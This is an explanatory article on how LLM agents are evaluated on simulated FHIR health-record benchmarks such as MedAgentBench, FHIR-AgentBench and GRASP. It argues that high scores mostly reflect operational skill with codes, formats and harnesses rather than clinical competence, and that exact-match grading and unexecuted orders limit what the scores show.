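# What medical FHIR benchmarks show about LLM agents: operating a test record system versus clinical competence

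## Patient records, FHIR and the benchmarks that test agents on them

Hospitals keep test results, diagnoses, prescriptions and orders in databases called electronic health records. Doctors and nurses read and update them all day, and much of that work is clerical, which makes it an obvious job for AI agents. An agent here is a large language model that repeatedly sends a request to the record system and reads the reply until it declares the task finished. Live patient records are a bad place to test agents, so researchers test them on simulated record systems. Jiang, Black and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University published *MedAgentBench*, which they believe was the first such benchmark. Software reads and writes data in these systems over the web through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard that represents health data as typed, linked records.

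Scores on MedAgentBench can rise steeply without any change to the model's weights. In *GRASP*, Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, work through practice tasks and write short instructions for itself, called skills, based on its failures. With a small set of these skills, called a skill library, in its prompt, the model's success rate on tasks it had not practised rose from 40.6% to 88.8%. The researchers warn that the skills are "policies tuned to a benchmark rather than medical expertise".

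The jump and the warning are compatible once we distinguish three things that a phrase like "medical task" can cover. Operational skill is knowing how to get a particular system to accept a task: which call to send, which identifier and code to put in it, and what form the answer must take. A clinical decision rule, such as "Replace potassium when the blood level is below 3.5", links findings about a patient to a diagnosis or an action and is justified by evidence about patients. Clinical competence is the ability to judge what a patient needs and to act on it safely, including when the record is incomplete or the instruction is wrong. An experienced nurse who changes hospitals already has clinical competence but spends the first weeks acquiring operational skill. A benchmark score can reflect any mixture of operational skill and clinical competence, and readers can identify the mixture only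 from the content of the tasks.

### One patient in FHIR

One of MedAgentBench's published examples involves a patient named Kevin Vasquez, born on November 19, 1953. The Stanford team generated the fake name with software, but the chart comes from a real patient, with identifying details removed. FHIR breaks such a chart into small typed records called resources. A Patient resource holds the name, birth date and identifiers. Each laboratory result or blood pressure reading is an Observation, with a value, a unit and a time. A drug order is a MedicationRequest, while an order for a service, such as a blood test, a scan or a referral to a surgeon, is a ServiceRequest. Diagnoses are stored in Condition resources.

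The resources link to one another. An Observation carries a link to the Patient it belongs to, and a MedicationRequest may name its drug only through a link to a separate Medication resource. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a graph, in contrast to the flat tables of an ordinary database. In one error it analyses, an agent had to count a patient's prescriptions for famotidine, a drug that reduces stomach acid, during the last hospital visit. The agent fetched all 77 of the patient's medication orders, searched them for the word "famotidine", found nothing and answered zero. The correct answer was one, but the drug's name was in the Medication resource that the order linked to.

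Agents read and write records through ordinary web requests. A GET request fetches data. Its address specifies a type of resource and some search terms, such as Observation resources with a given patient and code, and the server returns all the matches in a package called a Bundle. A POST request sends the server a new resource to file, written in the data format JSON. For example, an agent sends a GET to look up a potassium level and a POST containing a MedicationRequest to order potassium tablets.

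Both need to identify the patient, who has two identifiers. The hospital issues a medical record number (MRN), which clinicians use when they talk about a patient. Mr Vasquez's is S6200102. The FHIR server gives every resource its own id, and resources link to each other by these ids. Whether a patient's MRN and FHIR id match depends on the installation. In MedAgentBench's examples, an agent can put the MRN in the patient field of a search. In FHIR-AgentBench, the questions give a number such as 10018081, but the retrieval tools use the patient's FHIR id. An agent that searches one system as it would the other can get an empty result for a patient who has many records.

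Codes are the other thing an agent has to get right. Since "potassium", "K" and "serum potassium" may all mean the same test, resources carry codes from published vocabularies:

- LOINC covers laboratory tests and measurements. Serum potassium is 2823-3, and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, is 4548-4.
- SNOMED covers clinical concepts broadly, including diagnoses, findings and procedures. MedAgentBench uses a SNOMED code, 306181000000106, for a referral to orthopedic surgery.
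- NDC, the US National Drug Code, identifies one company's packaged product. The replacement potassium in MedAgentBench is 40032-917-01.
- RxNorm, from the US National Library of Medicine, identifies a drug at a given strength and form whoever makes it, so that two NDC codes can correspond to a single RxNorm code.

Hospitals also have their own codes. In MedAgentBench, magnesium is "MG", blood glucose is "GLU" and blood pressure is "BP". A single task can require two codes for the same test, as when the agent finds the last HbA1c result under the local code "A1C" and orders a new test under LOINC 4548-4. An agent can also miss a record because it uses the international standard code. Lee and colleagues describe one that had to find the first time on a given day that a patient's respiratory rate was below 23. It searched under 9279-1, the LOINC code for respiratory rate, and reported that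 no such observation existed. The database contained a reading of 21 breaths a minute at 2 a.m., but it files respiratory rate under the local code 220210. The mistake was about the database's codes rather than medicine, and a new doctor at that hospital who had to type in codes could make it too.

### The design of MedAgentBench

MedAgentBench consists of a FHIR server, the charts of 100 Stanford patients, and 300 tasks of 10 types. Two internal medicine physicians wrote the tasks, choosing common work that a computer agent could plausibly take over. Some tasks are lookups, such as finding a medical record number, the latest magnesium level or the average blood glucose over 24 hours. Others involve recording a blood pressure, ordering a test, writing a referral, or ordering a drug if a laboratory value is low. Half of the tasks require only reading the record, and the other half require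 writing to it, often after reading it first.

The team drew the patients at random from people who had an inpatient sodium test ordered on the morning of November 13, 2023. Their charts contain 785,207 records, of which 563,426 are Observations. The team cleaned the data by keeping only six types of vital sign, dropping diagnoses with a missing name, code or date, and removing "take as needed" drug orders. The extract consists of laboratory results, vital signs, procedures, diagnoses and medication orders, and leaves out the free-text notes in which clinicians explain their thinking about the patient.

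An agent works on this in a loop of at most eight rounds. Its prompt contains the task and a description of nine functions. Six search for patients, conditions, laboratory results, vital signs, medication orders and procedures, and three record new vital signs, medication orders and procedure orders. In each round, the agent must either send a GET request, send a POST request, or finish with a list of answers. After a GET, the program that runs the test passes the server's raw reply to the agent.

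A POST never reaches the server. Real writes would require restarting the server before every task, which takes about 90 seconds. Instead, the program only checks that the proposed record is readable JSON, returns a success message to the model, and saves the transcript for a grader to compare with the expected answer. This is a sensible way to save time, but it means the agent never has an order refused during a task and cannot confirm an order by reading it back, as a careful user of a real system would.

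Each task consists of an instruction, which is what a clinician would type, and a "context". The context stands for what the hospital's record administrators would supply, because codes, preferred drugs and local conventions differ between hospitals. In the potassium task, for example, the instruction is to check a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is low, to order replacement according to the dosing instructions. The context gives the current date and time, the NDC code of the potassium product, the LOINC code of the test and the dosing rule itself. The rule is to order 10 milliequivalents by mouth for every 0.1 below the threshold of 3.5, so the right order for a patient at 3.2 is 30 milliequivalents.

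The task supplies the clinical decision rule, and the agent has to apply it, which takes reading, some arithmetic and checking whether the rule's condition is met. The agent does not have to know the rule already or ask whether it suits the patient. A physician would want to know how well the patient's kidneys were working before giving potassium, since failing kidneys do not clear it properly, but the sample task does not mention kidney function. Leaving such questions with the hospital is reasonable for a tool that is supposed to follow local policy, though it means that a correct potassium order is only limited evidence of the agent's medical judgment.

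The successful run that Jiang and colleagues print in full is simpler still. The model has to find the MRN of the patient with Mr Vasquez's name and date of birth. In the first round, it sends a GET request to the Patient section of the server with three search terms, the family name, the given name and the birth date. The server returns a Bundle with his Patient resource, whose identifiers include an entry labelled "Medical Record Number" with the value S6200102. The test program passes this text to the model with a reminder to finish if it has all the answers. In the second round, the model finishes with a list containing only that value, and the task counts as a success. The task required only operational skill, since the model had to know the names of FHIR's search terms, pick the right string out of a nested reply, and return it with no words around it.

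Some researchers think that tests of this design make even the operational side too easy. HealthRex's *SimEHR* simulates the screens that physicians use, with mouse and keyboard input. Its developers object that in tests run through a programming interface, the model receives information that is already gathered and cleanly formatted. Such tests don't measure whether it can find the right tab, read a scanned report or notice a result that nobody flagged. The objection applies only partly to MedAgentBench, because its agents must search hundreds of thousands of records themselves, although everything they find is already structured.

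### Two further task sets

In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues added 300 tasks to the original 300, partly to test whether an agent they had improved using the old tasks could handle unfamiliar ones. Sam Postelnik gave OpenAI's o3 the full records of two patients, the list of available FHIR tools and ten of the original tasks as examples, and had it propose ten new tasks per patient. Kameron Black, an internal medicine physician who had also worked on the first benchmark, rated the proposals for clinical relevance, fit with hospital policy, complexity and feasibility, and picked ten. Postelnik then made 30 versions of each with different patients. Eric Chen, who ran the agent, had not seen the new tasks beforehand and did not adjust the agent to them.

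The new tasks have more steps and a more clinical flavour:

| Kind of task | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| Cancer follow-up | Confirm a diagnosis of kidney cancer; if the last abdominal CT is over three months old, order another and a referral |
| Opioid safety | Find active opioid orders without a matching order for naloxone, the overdose antidote, and add one |
| Catheter check | If a urinary catheter has been in for over 48 hours with no removal order, order its removal |
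| Thyroid protocol | Read two thyroid tests and choose between starting a drug and repeating the tests |
| Vaccination | If the last influenza vaccine was over 365 days ago, order a new one |

These tasks resemble things a good hospital doctor monitors, but the protocol again comes with the task. For the thyroid patients, the context gives the cut-off values, the drug, the starting dose of 25 micrograms and the number of weeks until the next test. The 30 versions of each task also share one structure, so the 300 tasks amount to ten procedures with different patients, and an agent that can solve one version has a good chance of solving the other 29. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) uses the name MedAgentBench v2 differently, for a set of 600 tasks, presumably the old and the new together.

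FHIR-AgentBench is narrower. It has 2,931 questions, each about a single patient, and the agent only reads records, without ordering or recording anything. The questions are based on an earlier collection gathered from hospital staff, and the data is a FHIR version of MIMIC-IV, a public database of real, de-identified hospital records. Typically, the agent has to find when a patient last had a phosphate test, or whether the first hospital visit produced any diagnosis. About 24% of the questions have an empty answer. The team kept these on purpose because in real work the information sought is often missing.

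The difficulty is in searching the record. An average patient has about 9,000 resources, and the whole record comes to about 3 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), far more than the 32,000 that the researchers allowed an agent to hold at once. Most questions need two resources or fewer, though one needs 2,257. Agents answer in free text, and another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judges whether the answers are correct. It agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a sample of 500. The best agent, which could search repeatedly and write Python code to process the results, answered 50% of the questions correctly. The same model with the same search tools but no code answered 20% correctly. The gap largely reflects the ability to handle nested data, because the questions require little medical knowledge.

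### What models score

When MedAgentBench came out in early 2025, the best of the 12 models tested was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, which solved 69.67% of the tasks. It solved 85.33% of the tasks that only required reading records but 54.00% of those that required writing to them. Its success rate also fell as the number of steps rose, from 100% on one-step tasks to 81.67% on two-step tasks and 23.33% on those with three or more. Jiang and colleagues concluded that no model was reliable enough for such work.

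That has since changed. R&D World reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 92.3%, a result Anthropic presented when it announced its healthcare products. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features*, dates that launch to January 11, 2026. By July, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) reported in *Cura 1T* that several models had similar scores near the top. Their own model, Cura 1T, is a version of the open model Kimi-K2.6 that the company Actava AI trained further for healthcare. It scored 94.0%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 by about one task in 300.

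| Model | MedAgentBench score | Set-up | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 69.67% | Original prompt, model writes raw web requests | Jiang and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.0% | Redesigned tools and prompt, no memory | Chen, Postelnik and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.3% | Extended reasoning, built-in tool use | R&D World |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.5% | No skills, held-out portion of the tasks | Moll and colleagues |
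| GPT-5.4, low reasoning effort | 45.1% | No skills, held-out portion of the tasks | Moll and colleagues |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 84.7% | Built-in tool use | Chen, Qi and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4% | Built-in tool use | Chen, Qi and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | Built-in tool use | Chen, Qi and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.7% | Built-in tool use | Chen, Qi and colleagues |
| Cura 1T | 94.0% | Built-in tool use | Chen, Qi and colleagues |

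This table should not be read as a ranking, because the scores also depend on the prompt, the tools and the selection of tasks. GPT-4.1 appears twice, at 91.0% and 45.5%, presumably with the same medical knowledge. For the higher score, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues replaced the hand-written web requests with ready-made search and order functions, added a calculator and a function for returning answers in the right data type, and put examples of good and bad answer formats into the prompt. They also instructed the model to plan ahead and read conditions carefully. None of these changes added medical knowledge. The two scores come from different experiments, so the whole 45-point gap cannot be attributed to the tools. But the gap is about as large as the 48-point gain that gpt-oss-120b got from its skill library, which is a reason to be cautious about attributing such a gain to clinical learning.

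In the Cura 1T experiments, the base model often chose the intended clinical action but wrote a record that failed because a required field was missing, a code was wrong or the contents did not match the request. One round of training on synthetic examples of such writes raised its score from 84.7% to 94.3%. A later round raised an intermediate version's score to 97.3% by correcting a fault in the test configuration.

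Anthropic's announcement said that detailed simulations of medical tasks are the evaluations that correlate most closely with real-world usefulness. R&D World commented that tests like MedAgentBench measure well-defined tasks with verifiable answers and leave out decisions that depend on judgment. Both can be true, since a hospital may have plenty of use for an agent that carries out well-defined orders. Still, a score above 90% on MedAgentBench predicts little about harder work. GPT-5.5 scores 89.4% on MedAgentBench but 46.3% on *PhysicianBench* (2026), whose longer tasks also run on a FHIR server. On *HealthAgentBench* (2026), which adds medical images and free text to the structured records, the strongest agent runs on the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and succeeds on 57.3% of the tasks.

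## What exact-match scoring counts as success

MedAgentBench scores every task as a success or a failure, with no partial credit. Sacoransky (2025), in *Review of: "MedAgentBench"*, asked the Stanford team to explain more clearly how it measures success. The benchmark uses a grader made up of short programs, each of which checks one type of task after the agent finishes. The checks differ between tasks that read from the record and tasks that write to it.

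When a task asks for a fact from the record, the grader finds the reference answer by searching the same server, then compares it with the list that the agent returned. The score doesn't depend on how the agent found the value.

When a task asks for an order or a new measurement, the grader extracts the POST requests from the transcript and applies rules to the payload, the JSON record the agent proposed to file. Chen and colleagues wrote a checking program for each of the ten task types added in *MedAgentBench v2*. The thyroid program checks for two high readings in the chart, then for a prescription of the thyroid drug levothyroxine and orders for repeat tests. It also requires correct entries for resource type, status, intent and patient. If a chart does not meet the condition for an order, the correct number of orders is zero.

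Moll and colleagues report exact-match accuracy against reference answers and "FHIR-server state". According to their appendix, the grader compares answers to questions with a fixed snapshot of the server, but it judges orders from the transcript alone. It never reads a record that an agent has written, though the phrase "FHIR-server state" might suggest that it does.

### Orders that never take effect

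No POST request reaches the server, so there is no stored order to read back. The test program returns a success message for any readable JSON, so an order for a hundred times the right dose gets the same reply as a correct one.

An order in MedAgentBench triggers no alert and has no later consequence, so the score doesn't measure how an agent responds to a warning or to a patient who gets worse. In a hospital, the server may refuse a record that lacks a required field, the ordering software may warn about an allergy, and a pharmacist may query the dose. After the patient has taken the drug, the next blood test shows whether it worked. In *Review of: "MedAgentBench"*, Spethmann (2025) similarly criticizes the benchmark for leaving out follow-up visits and treatment plans that change over time.

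No attempt changes the server, so every agent sees the same charts. However, this also means that no agent can practise checking its changes. Moll and colleagues say that an agent in a real record system must "verify that changes were written".

An expected answer that is never executed can be wrong for a working system, as one v2 task shows. The agent has to find duplicate orders for heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and discontinue the older one. GPT-4.1 failed. Chen and colleagues explain that it did not recognise that discontinuing an order requires issuing a MedicationRequest for the same drug with a status of cancelled or completed. However, the agent's tools can create medication orders but not change existing ones, and creating a record in FHIR leaves existing records unchanged. On a live server, the expected answer would therefore normally add a cancelled order to the chart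 and leave both heparin orders active, unless the hospital's own software linked the orders. An agent that learned this convention could pass the task while leaving a patient on twice the intended heparin.

Even after a server files an order, the order is only a request. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026) points out that a MedicationRequest does not establish that anyone gave the drug.

### Correct answers that fail

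A doctor who asked for a patient's latest HbA1c would be happy with "The last HbA1C value is 5.4%", but the grader marks it wrong because the expected answer is the list [5.4].

Another v2 task asks for a patient's average heart rate over the past 6 hours and the past 12 hours. When a patient had no readings in either period, the agent returned a single -1, the benchmark's code for missing data, but the grader required the pair (-1, -1). Chen and colleagues say that the agent's clinical logic was correct but its answer was in the wrong format. That seems right, since the agent had correctly found that there were no readings to average.

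Sometimes an instruction has two reasonable readings. One of the original tasks is to find the latest HbA1c result and order a new test if the result is more than a year old. The instruction does not specify what to do for a patient who has never had the test, and the agent sometimes placed an order and sometimes did not. The grader requires the answer [-1] and a new order. This is sensible medicine, but a careful person could also have concluded that the condition for ordering was not met. A colleague would ask which was intended, but the v2 prompt includes the instruction "Do not ask any clarifying questions to the user".

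Search limits cause a different kind of failure. To save tokens, Chen and colleagues capped each of the agent's searches at 200 records, while the grader's searches can return up to 5,000. The charts average about 7,850 records per patient. Searching by code returns far fewer, but if a patient has more than 200 matching readings, the agent receives less data than the grader. The agent can then reason correctly about everything it received and still get the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the cap may have caused some of the recorded errors.

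Strong models also fail tasks by running out of actions. A FHIR server returns long search results in pages, and the agent has to make another request for each further page. In the experiments of Moll and colleagues, an agent has eight actions per task. On two of the v2 task types, GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort used all eight on 37–40% of its attempts. That comes to six or seven of the 64 test tasks in a run, or about ten percentage points of the score. None of the six learning methods the researchers tried reduced the problem. Running out of actions is not a clinical mistake, but the limit does measure something useful, because a hospital pays for every request and a more specific search might have avoided the paging.

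Other failures are correctly marked as failures. The agent in *MedAgentBench v2* solved 266 of the 300 new tasks, and one of its errors was on a task to stop all drugs that prolong the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat that can lead to a dangerous rhythm when it lengthens. The agent cancelled one order for ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, but missed another that had no code and named the drug only in free text. On a ward, the patient would have kept getting the drug, but the score counts this error the same as the missing second -1.

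### The potassium order, worked through

The potassium task is a good place to see what a correct order establishes. When the level is low, the agent must order a repeat blood test for 8 a.m. the next day as well as the replacement potassium. In milliequivalents, the dosing rule in the prompt amounts to

dose = 100 × (3.5 − potassium level).

A patient at 3.1 is 0.4 below the threshold, so the order should be for 40 milliequivalents. At 2.5, the gap is 1.0 and the rule gives 100 milliequivalents. The rule has no maximum dose and no level below which it stops applying.

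The order for 40 milliequivalents of potassium is routine for an adult who can swallow and whose kidneys work. Before signing it, a clinician would check the patient's kidney function, whether they take one of the common blood pressure drugs that make the body retain potassium, and whether anyone has already ordered a replacement. The clinician would also want a magnesium level, since low magnesium makes low potassium hard to correct. The sample task requires none of these checks, and an agent loses no credit for skipping them.

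Doctors commonly treat a potassium level of 2.5 as severe, and the main danger is an abnormal heart rhythm. They usually start by examining the patient and doing an electrocardiogram. Treatment often includes intravenous potassium with heart monitoring, and another blood test within hours. For treating low potassium, US prescribing information for potassium chloride tablets gives a range of 40 to 100 milliequivalents a day, in divided doses of at most 20 or 40, depending on the product. A single oral dose of 100 milliequivalents would therefore not be acceptable. The same amount spread over a day could be acceptable for a stable patient with healthy kidneys, though many doctors would not rely on tablets alone or wait until the next morning to repeat the test.

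Under exact-match scoring, an agent passes only if its order matches the one the rule produces. It would fail if it divided the dose, chose the intravenous route or asked for a doctor to see the patient first. The potassium score measures whether the agent can find the right laboratory value, compare it with a threshold, multiply, copy the correct drug code and place no order when the level is normal. These skills are useful, and people make mistakes in them too, but they amount to following a written protocol. An agent would get the same score for following a dangerous protocol.

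The task also tests how the agent interprets the instruction. Chen and colleagues found that their agent ordered the follow-up blood test even when the potassium was normal, because it did not apply the instruction's condition to the test. They concede that a person could misread the instruction in the same way. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the error as ordering the replacement potassium itself regardless of the level. The grader scores both mistakes as zero, although they are very different for the patient.

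### What new tools and prompts did for GPT-4.1

The redesign behind *MedAgentBench v2* raised GPT-4.1's score to 91.0% before Chen and colleagues added any memory of past failures. This is the clearest evidence of how much of the original difficulty came from the set-up.

Part of the redesign changed only the format of requests and answers. New functions replaced hand-written web requests, which had often been malformed. Examples in the prompt show the model that [10] is a good answer, that ["10"], the same number as text, is a bad one, and that it must never return an empty list. A model that scores higher because of these changes already had the right answer or was about to fetch it.

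The added calculator, by contrast, addresses errors that would be wrong in any format. Chen and colleagues credit it with a marked improvement on a task that requires averaging readings, and a nurse acting on a wrong average could be misled. The new guidance on conditions also addresses more than format. For a sentence of the form "If X, then do Y, and also do Z", Chen and colleagues instruct the model to "treat both Y and Z as conditional unless Z is clearly independent". An agent that follows this advice places fewer unnecessary orders, which would matter in a hospital. However, the example has the same structure as the potassium instruction, and Chen and colleagues developed the prompt by studying where agents failed on this benchmark, a process that the skill-learning methods later automated.

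So format explains some of the improvement, and better arithmetic and more careful reading explain some of the rest. The published scores can't be used to work out how much each contributed, because Chen and colleagues made all their changes together and report a single result, and the earlier best score, 69.67%, came from a different model.

Moll and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1, which helps with that last problem. Without skills, it had a success rate of 0.3% on the 60 tasks of types 6 and 7, one of which is the averaging task. In the redesigned version, it solved 273 of the 300 tasks. Only 240 of those belong to the other eight types, so it must have solved at least 33 of the same 60 tasks, or 55%. As with its overall scores, the two experiments differ in too many ways to show which feature of the set-up caused the difference.

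### The same model in different software

A model's harness is the software around it, which determines what the model sees, which tools it can call, how much of its own history it keeps, and when an attempt ends. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) measures the harness's effect in a controlled comparison, which is more reliable than comparing two papers because so much else changes between papers. It tested five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for a total of 8,025 attempts. The harnesses included OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which were built for programming and can run other companies' models.

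They then divided the variation in scores into parts. For a given kind of task, they write the average score of a run as

score = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run deviation.

The model effect is the difference between a model's average over all harnesses and the overall mean. The harness effect is the same difference for a harness's average over all models. The interaction measures whether a harness suits some models better than others, and the remainder is the difference between repeated runs. Summing the squares of each part gives its share of the total variation.

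Averaged over the four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, the interaction for 12% and repeated runs for 18%. The model matters most, then, but about a quarter of the variation depends on the harness in one way or another. On questions about a long patient history, that share was 40%. The results for gpt-oss-120b, the model that gained so much from learned skills, show how large the differences can be:

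| Harness | Clinical calculation | Facts from a long history | Clinical data workflows | Hospital web portals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroClaw | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| OpenClaw | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Hermes | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Codex | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Claude Code | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

A score of 1 means complete success on every task. On the long histories, the same model scored from 0.36 to 0.80 depending on the harness, but this model is unusually sensitive to that choice. The best harness had a clear lead over the next best in only two of the 20 combinations of model and task type, both with gpt-oss-120b in Claude Code.

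Much of the difference came from whether the agent delivered an answer. Wang and colleagues looked separately at the questions that a model answered in every harness. For calculation and long histories, scores on these shared questions differed by only 0.02–0.06 in eight of ten cases, while the proportion of tasks with any usable answer differed by up to 0.54. An agent that hits the time limit or fails to save its answer file gets the same zero as one that gives the wrong dose. MedAgentBench has the same problem. Wang and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the answer rate next to the score.

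One failure came from harnesses that save space by hiding the list of tools behind a search function. The models found the tool they needed but called it directly by name, and the harness rejected the call because it required them to go through another function. This happened in 95 of 96 calculation attempts with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which got the same score as before but used three times as many tokens. Turning off tool search in the Hermes harness raised that model's score on 12 web portal tasks from 0.17 to 0.50.

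The 25% figure does not carry over directly to the scores in the previous section, because none of the 107 tasks comes from MedAgentBench and the models are mid-sized open ones. *MedHarnessBench* (2026) tested a stronger model, GPT-5.5, in several harnesses on 20 tasks from each of three healthcare benchmarks, including PhysicianBench. A harness designed for healthcare raised final success on all three benchmarks, while the general-purpose harnesses, including Claude Code, raised it in only three of nine comparisons. The sample is small, but it suggests that adding software does not automatically help and that the harness's fit with the task matters even for a leading model.

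### Why researchers match exactly, and what else they could do

Exact matching is cheap and reproducible. At the prices Chen and colleagues report for GPT-4.1, running all 300 tasks costs about $9 in model fees, and grading takes no doctors' time. Researchers can therefore run thousands of attempts automatically, which methods that learn from failures depend on. The same transcript also gets the same mark in any laboratory.

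Strict scoring is well justified for orders. A record system cannot file an approximately correct drug code, and a dose without its unit is dangerous even if the reasoning behind it is sensible. Strict scoring also makes sense when a hospital connects an agent to software that expects a number, because the agent must then return 5.4 rather than a sentence containing it. It is less justified when a person reads the answer, since a person can understand a sentence or an answer missing its second -1.

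Researchers can grade answers to questions less strictly than by exact match. Wang and colleagues convert short answers to a standard form and compare them with a list of accepted variants, which keeps the grading automatic and repeatable. The language model that grades FHIR-AgentBench can accept an answer in a full sentence. But its 3% rate of disagreement with human reviewers would mean about nine wrong marks on 300 tasks, more than the gap of about one task between the leading models on MedAgentBench.

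A benchmark can instead execute orders and check the result. *FHIR-AgentEval* (Mokssit, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) has 43 tasks on managing appointments and genetic testing. Each runs on a server that the researchers can reset, and fixed rules check both the agent's reply and the server's final state. The researchers compared five versions of an agent, with and without access to the FHIR specification and a long-term memory. The best version with memory improved success on held-out tasks by 9.1% over the baseline. *PhysicianBench* also executes orders. Each task has its own server in an isolated container, preloaded with the patient's record, and when the agent creates an order, it gets the created record back. This setup avoids the restarts that led the MedAgentBench team to leave writes unexecuted.

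Checking the final state would expose the heparin problem, because the older order would still be active. It would also catch an order that the server refused, and it can accept different sequences of requests that lead to the same correct record. But someone still has to decide which final state is correct. A server will generally accept an order for 100 milliequivalents of potassium by mouth, and a grader built on the dosing rule will pass it. To make that order fail, whoever writes the grader has to know it is a bad order and decide whether a divided dose, an intravenous order or a message to the doctor on call should count as success instead.

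## How agents learn skills from benchmark failures

With its new tools and prompt, the agent in *MedAgentBench v2* still failed 27 of the original 300 tasks. Chen and colleagues therefore gave it a memory. When the agent fails a task, a language model writes a short note on how to handle such tasks, and the note is included in the agent's prompt from then on. GRASP develops the same idea by testing each proposed lesson on other tasks before keeping it.

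### A note for each failure

The model that writes the note receives the task, the agent's response, the evaluator's output and the agent's current prompt. Its instructions are to work out why the response was wrong, considering, among other things, "what the evaluation function tests", and to correct the main mistake in one to three sentences. Each note starts with "when asked", followed by the wording it applies to. A sample note in the instructions explains that "low" in an order to replace magnesium means below 1.5 mg/dL. The model already has the expected response, so it only needs to turn it into a rule and doesn't have to find it by trial and error.

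Chen and colleagues compare the agent to a new employee who improves through feedback. The comparison suits the HbA1c task, whose instruction does not cover patients who have never had the test. After one failure, the agent's memory contained a note to treat a missing result as more than a year old, return [-1] and order a new test. A supervisor might give a new employee the same rule, but the agent's correction came from the grading program.

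Memory raised the success rate from 91% to 98%. On the four task types that need three or more tool calls, the agent reached 96.67%, and it solved every potassium and HbA1c task.

To fill the memory, the researchers randomly chose five of the agent's failed tasks from each category and held out the remaining tasks for testing. Five failures from each of ten categories would make 50, but an agent that scores 91% fails only 27 tasks. Either some categories supplied fewer than five, or some failures came from an earlier version of the agent.

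It is also unclear which tasks the 98% covers. There are 120 tasks of the four harder types, and the 96.67% score on them equals 116 out of 120, which suggests that the final scores include the tasks used to write the notes. If so, the agent solved 294 tasks instead of 273, but for some of the 21 extra tasks its prompt already contained a correction based on the expected response. If the 98% covers only the held-out tasks, removing failures from the test would have raised the score even without any learning. For example, if 15 of the 27 failures had been used to write the notes, an agent that learned nothing would have scored 273 out of 285, or 95.8%.

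In both cases, the test tasks belong to the same ten types as the tasks the notes came from. The agent gets a familiar instruction for a different patient, so a note about what the grader requires for that instruction will usually apply.

One result might point to broader learning. After the researchers added the HbA1c note, the agent also stopped ordering unnecessary follow-up tests in the potassium task, which the note does not mention. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had picked up the "vibe" of the instructions. This is possible, since both instructions are conditional, but the researchers report no repeated runs that would rule out chance.

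The memory system cannot detect when a new note breaks a task the agent used to pass. Moll and colleagues tested this kind of memory with gpt-oss-120b in the original style of MedAgentBench, where the agent fails far more often. The model scored 40.6% without notes, 41.2% in a version that added notes after each failed task, and 34.4% in a version that added them after each batch of tasks. By the end of training, each version had accumulated more than 330 notes, or about 35,000 tokens, and Moll and colleagues think the useful ones got lost among the rest. The agent in *MedAgentBench v2* may have avoided this problem because it had far fewer failures to record.

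### One round of GRASP

Moll and colleagues first set aside two of MedAgentBench's ten task types entirely. They divided the 30 tasks of each remaining type into 12 for practice, 10 for validation and 8 for testing, which makes 96, 80 and 64 tasks in total. The agent goes through the practice tasks five times in batches of 48, so it has ten chances to change its skill library. The same model attempts the tasks and writes the skills. Each round has five steps:

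1. The agent attempts the 48 tasks with its current library, and the grader marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
2. The model labels each failure by its mechanism, such as sending a search before it has looked up the patient's id. It reuses old labels where they fit. The first batch produces about 12 labels, and the total reaches about 22 by the tenth.
3. For these groups of failures, the model proposes up to four edits to the library. An edit can add, change or remove a skill, and the library can hold at most ten. The model can see the expected answers during this step.
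4. The program selects 36 practice tasks from earlier runs, none of them in the current batch. The agent had failed 18 of them and passed the other 18. It now attempts all 36 with the current library, and again with a separate copy of the library for each proposed edit.
5. The program compares the results and accepts one edit or none.

The comparison in the last step is the gate. It accepts an edit *c* only if

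(F(c) − F₀) − (R(c) − R₀) > 0 and R(c) ≤ R₀.

F(c) is how many of the 18 previously failed tasks the agent passes with the edited library, and R(c) is how many of the 18 previously passed tasks it fails with that library. F₀ and R₀ are the same counts with the current library. They are often above zero because the library may have changed since the agent's earlier attempts. The left side of the first condition is the edit's net gain, which is the additional fixes minus the additional failures. Moll and colleagues call these additional failures regressions. An edit must meet the second condition no matter how many tasks it fixes.

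If several edits meet both conditions, GRASP takes the one with the highest net gain. If that edit makes some previously passed tasks fail, the model uses the transcripts to try to write a narrower version. The narrower version replaces the original only if it has a higher net gain and stays within the limit. A regression caused by a malformed request counts twice in the net gain but only once towards the limit.

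An invented example shows how the hard limit can decide the outcome. Suppose that with the current library the agent passes 4 of the 18 tasks it used to fail and fails 2 of the 18 it used to pass, so F₀ = 4 and R₀ = 2. The model proposes four edits:

| Proposed edit | F(c) | R(c) | Net gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: order a new test whenever the chart has no result | 11 | 3 | 7 − 1 = 6 | Rejected, because 3 is more than 2 |
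| B: do this only for HbA1c | 8 | 2 | 4 − 0 = 4 | Accepted |
| C: return numbers without quotation marks | 5 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Meets both conditions, but B has a higher gain |
| D: write a longer plan before each search | 4 | 2 | 0 − 0 = 0 | Rejected, because it gains nothing |

Edit A fixes three more tasks than edit B, but it also makes the agent order a test in one extra case where the grader expects none. The hard limit excludes A even though its net gain is higher. This cautious rule makes sense for an agent that is supposed to stay reliable at work it can already do.

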